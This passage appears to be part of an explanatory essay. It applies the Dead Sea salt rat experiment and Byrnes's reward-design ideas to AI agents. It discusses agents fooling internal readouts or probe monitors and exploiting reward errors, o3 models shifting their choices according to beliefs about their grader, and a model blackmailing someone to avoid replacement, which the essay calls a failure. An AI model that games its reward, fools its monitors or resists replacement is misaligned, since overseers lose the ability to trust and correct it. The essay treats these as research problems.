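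Hamidi and Deacon also caution that calling DNA "code" leaves out much of what makes an animal work, because DNA is inert without a living system to read it.

### Where Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagreed

Byrnes replied that he and Yudkowsky had different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes would agree with Yudkowsky if an automated process designed the whole agent, as evolution designed the whole brain. But he was imagining programmers who write a general learning algorithm and then a separate "steering subsystem" that sends it rewards. The simplest steering subsystem would reward exactly what the programmers wanted. Byrnes expected this to be unreliable, because the agent might extrapolate wrongly to new situations or sabotage the subsystem. He was interested in the rat's salt circuits as an example of a better approach.

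Byrnes also conceded that "trying" was a metaphor, and that the essay should have said the genome installed the goal in the part of the brain that learns, not in the whole brain. Neither of them thought that rats want reproductive fitness.

Another reader noted that the genome installed a desire for salt but not for fitness, which may mean that simple but abstract goals are hard to install in a brain. Salt, unlike fitness, has a taste. By the same reasoning, it should be easier to make a robot want battery charge than to make it want to be honest.

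Today's language models fit Byrnes's table fairly well, since people write the learning algorithm and choose the reward. But their programmers don't build in anything like the salt circuits. The genome-as-code analogy therefore suggests that programmers could add something similar, while Yudkowsky's analogy describes the risk of relying on selection alone.

### What the corrected account supports

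In 2020 Byrnes described the rats as following a foresighted plan to get salt. But nibbling the lever had never produced any salt, a fact added in a 2022 correction. On Byrnes's later account, expecting salt simply motivates the rats to do whatever they are thinking of doing, and they were thinking about the lever because it had just appeared.

This, together with the limits that *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* puts on the innate rule, supports a narrower conclusion than the original essay drew. Evolution may have given rats a favourable reaction to salt they expect very soon, but the experiment doesn't show that evolution gave them a goal they can plan for several steps ahead.

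### The three parts of the rat's success

If the reaction is innate, the rat needs a sensor for its shortage, a readout of what it expects to happen, and a built-in rule that connects the two. The table compares the rat with a simulated agent that has bodily variables, like those in EVAAA, and with a language model.

| Part | Rat | Simulated agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor for the need | Brain signals of a salt shortage | Direct readings of variables such as hydration | Usually only text, such as a stated energy level |
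| Readout of expectations | Small predictors of tastes and other bodily events | Available if the agent predicts its own variables | Possible from its activations, but ordinary training doesn't use one |
| Rule joining them | Innate circuits | A drive formula, usually applied after the event | None built in |

The simulated agent is the closer match. It has the sensor by design. The model-based version of homeostatic reinforcement learning supplies the other two parts, because the agent predicts its internal levels and applies the drive formula to them while choosing an action.

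A language model lacks most of this. Byrnes notes in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a reward model reads only the text the language model produces, not what the language model was thinking or expecting. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" because they depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and says almost every reward in the AI literature is of this kind.

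Language models also acquire their abilities differently from animals. Byrnes argued in 2025 that most of the models' abilities came from pretraining on text, not from reinforcement learning. According to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, aligning a future agent that learns mainly by reinforcement is a different and much harder problem than aligning current language models. Lessons from the rat's reward circuits may therefore apply better to such agents than to language models.

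A language model could still behave like the rat. Its training text covers salt cravings and flat batteries, so it can work out what a robot needs at 5% charge. Similarly, the rats might have learned from mild shortages earlier in life. The model's behavior would show that it has relevant knowledge, but not that anyone had built in a want. The o3 checkpoints that OpenAI tested also changed their choices when their beliefs about the grader changed, without any innate rule. To test a language model on an unfamiliar need, researchers would have to keep mentions of that need out of its training text, which is much harder than controlling a rat's diet.

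### Rewarding an agent for what it expects

In a 2020 essay, Byrnes suggested that programmers could build the missing readout. Byrnes thought signals from the taste buds train a rat's salt predictor, which then also responds when the rat only imagines salt. An AI could have a similar module that reads its internal activity and rewards it for "thinking about the right things". Byrnes did not know whether this was a good design.

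The robot's module could learn which patterns of activity come before external power reaches the robot's terminals. Suppose the module outputs p, the strength of the robot's expectation of power, and m is the fraction of battery charge that is missing. A simple rule would give the thought of charging a reward of m × p. At 5% charge, a plan that raises p to 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With a full battery, the same plan would receive no reward because m is 0.

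This rule is flawed because the robot could keep earning reward by daydreaming about its charger. After readers questioned whether merely thinking of salt is rewarding, Byrnes revised the rule so that the reward depends on the change in expectation. The robot would then earn 0.76 when it formed the plan and lose 0.76 if it dropped the plan, so a daydream would earn nothing overall. Byrnes no longer thinks this explains why the rats nibbled the lever, but still considers it right in other contexts.

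*Reward Function Design* explains why it can help to reward thoughts as well as events. If an animal found a spider unpleasant only while looking at it, the animal would learn to solve the problem by closing its eyes. A readout that responds to the belief that a spider is nearby keeps the experience unpleasant until the spider is gone.

The readout must not unlearn this response. Byrnes suggests that the brain's detector for other people learns only when people are present. It still responds to thoughts of absent friends but doesn't learn from them, so compassion for those friends doesn't fade. The robot's module would similarly need to stop learning while the robot is only thinking about the charger. Otherwise, every such thought would count as a false alarm, and the module would eventually respond only to actual contact.

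But an agent might learn to satisfy the readout without meeting the need. Byrnes considered a version in which the learning part of the brain sends its own "salt" signal and is rewarded for sending it when the rat tastes salt. Such a rat might learn to send the signal whenever it was short of salt, whatever it was thinking about. A separate readout is harder to control. People can't salivate at will, for example, although imagining a salty cracker helps a little.

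Byrnes later added that each successful trick gives the readout a new example to learn from, although the agent may still manage to keep fooling it. This defence works only while the readout is learning, but the protection for thoughts about absent things requires that learning to stop. Byrnes has no neat solution to this conflict. An agent whose wants closely fit its reward will exploit errors in that reward. If designers pause the learning, the agent's wants will depend more on the order of its experiences and on how it extends old concepts to new cases.

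Two experiments have used internal activity as a reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training a language model with rewards from *probes*, small programs that estimate from the model's activations whether a statement is true. Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed the method, reports that the model made fewer false statements, without unwanted side effects. The probes also remained useful as monitors after training, which is encouraging because they should have become poor monitors if the model had simply learned to fool them.

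*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* studies a model that controls simulated robots. Some of the model's internal features tracked the task and seemed to be associated with success. The researchers used these features as an internal reward for choosing among possible actions. This produced much higher reward than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often. The researchers did not train the model on this reward, so it could not have learned to exploit it. The features were a poor guide to success once they were used to select actions.

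Neither experiment tied its reward to a changing need, so neither tested the rat's whole mechanism. One commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that human compassion proves there is a stable way to connect readouts to rewards, because compassion depends on activity in a learned model of the world and yet doesn't disappear with age. The commenter thinks that other ways would make AI more dangerous, and that a theory is needed to tell the two kinds apart.

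### What an AI could need

All of this assumes that the agent has needs that its motivations can follow. Hamidi and Deacon trace an animal's needs to its metabolism, which requires a constant supply of energy and materials to keep the animal alive. They argue that a formal account of agents should start from a body that has something at stake, although they don't think this is enough to explain human agency.

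By this standard, even the delivery robot hardly has needs. A starved rat is dead, but a robot with a flat battery works again once someone charges it. Until then it can't deliver parcels, which matters because its operators want them delivered. A language model also depends on electricity, but a power cut leaves its stored weights unchanged.

A looser standard would count any operating limit as a need, including a battery level or a token budget. Another would count whatever serves the purpose that designers gave the system. It is also possible to say that a system without a body needs nothing at all. These answers lead to different judgements about the same behaviour:

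| What counts as a need | Robot at 5% charge | Language model almost out of tokens | Language model about to be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within operating limits | Charging | More tokens, or using fewer | Possibly avoiding replacement |
| Serving the designers' purpose | Charging, if it has more work to do | Finishing what it can and reporting the rest honestly | Nothing that conflicts with replacement |
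| Nothing | None | None | None |

The last column shows the danger of borrowing too much from biology. If continuing to run counts as a need, then a model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement has a motivation that follows its need, but designers would call its behaviour a failure. It is therefore reasonable to base a robot's maintenance on its operating limits, but those limits should count only as far as they serve the system's purpose.

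Developers, operators and users may have different purposes for an AI agent, and its reward may not match any of those purposes. The purposes also come from outside the agent, so a change in its internal state doesn't necessarily change what it should do.

If a language model needs nothing, these disputes don't arise. Researchers could still change its beliefs or activations and record what it does, but they would have to choose a standard before calling any response right or wrong. Animal research would then help them more in designing tests than in predicting the results.

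If the standard is whether a system serves its purpose, designers also need a way to measure that, and no such measure exists for honesty. A probe for false statements is a partial substitute, but it can misclassify true statements as false, or the reverse.
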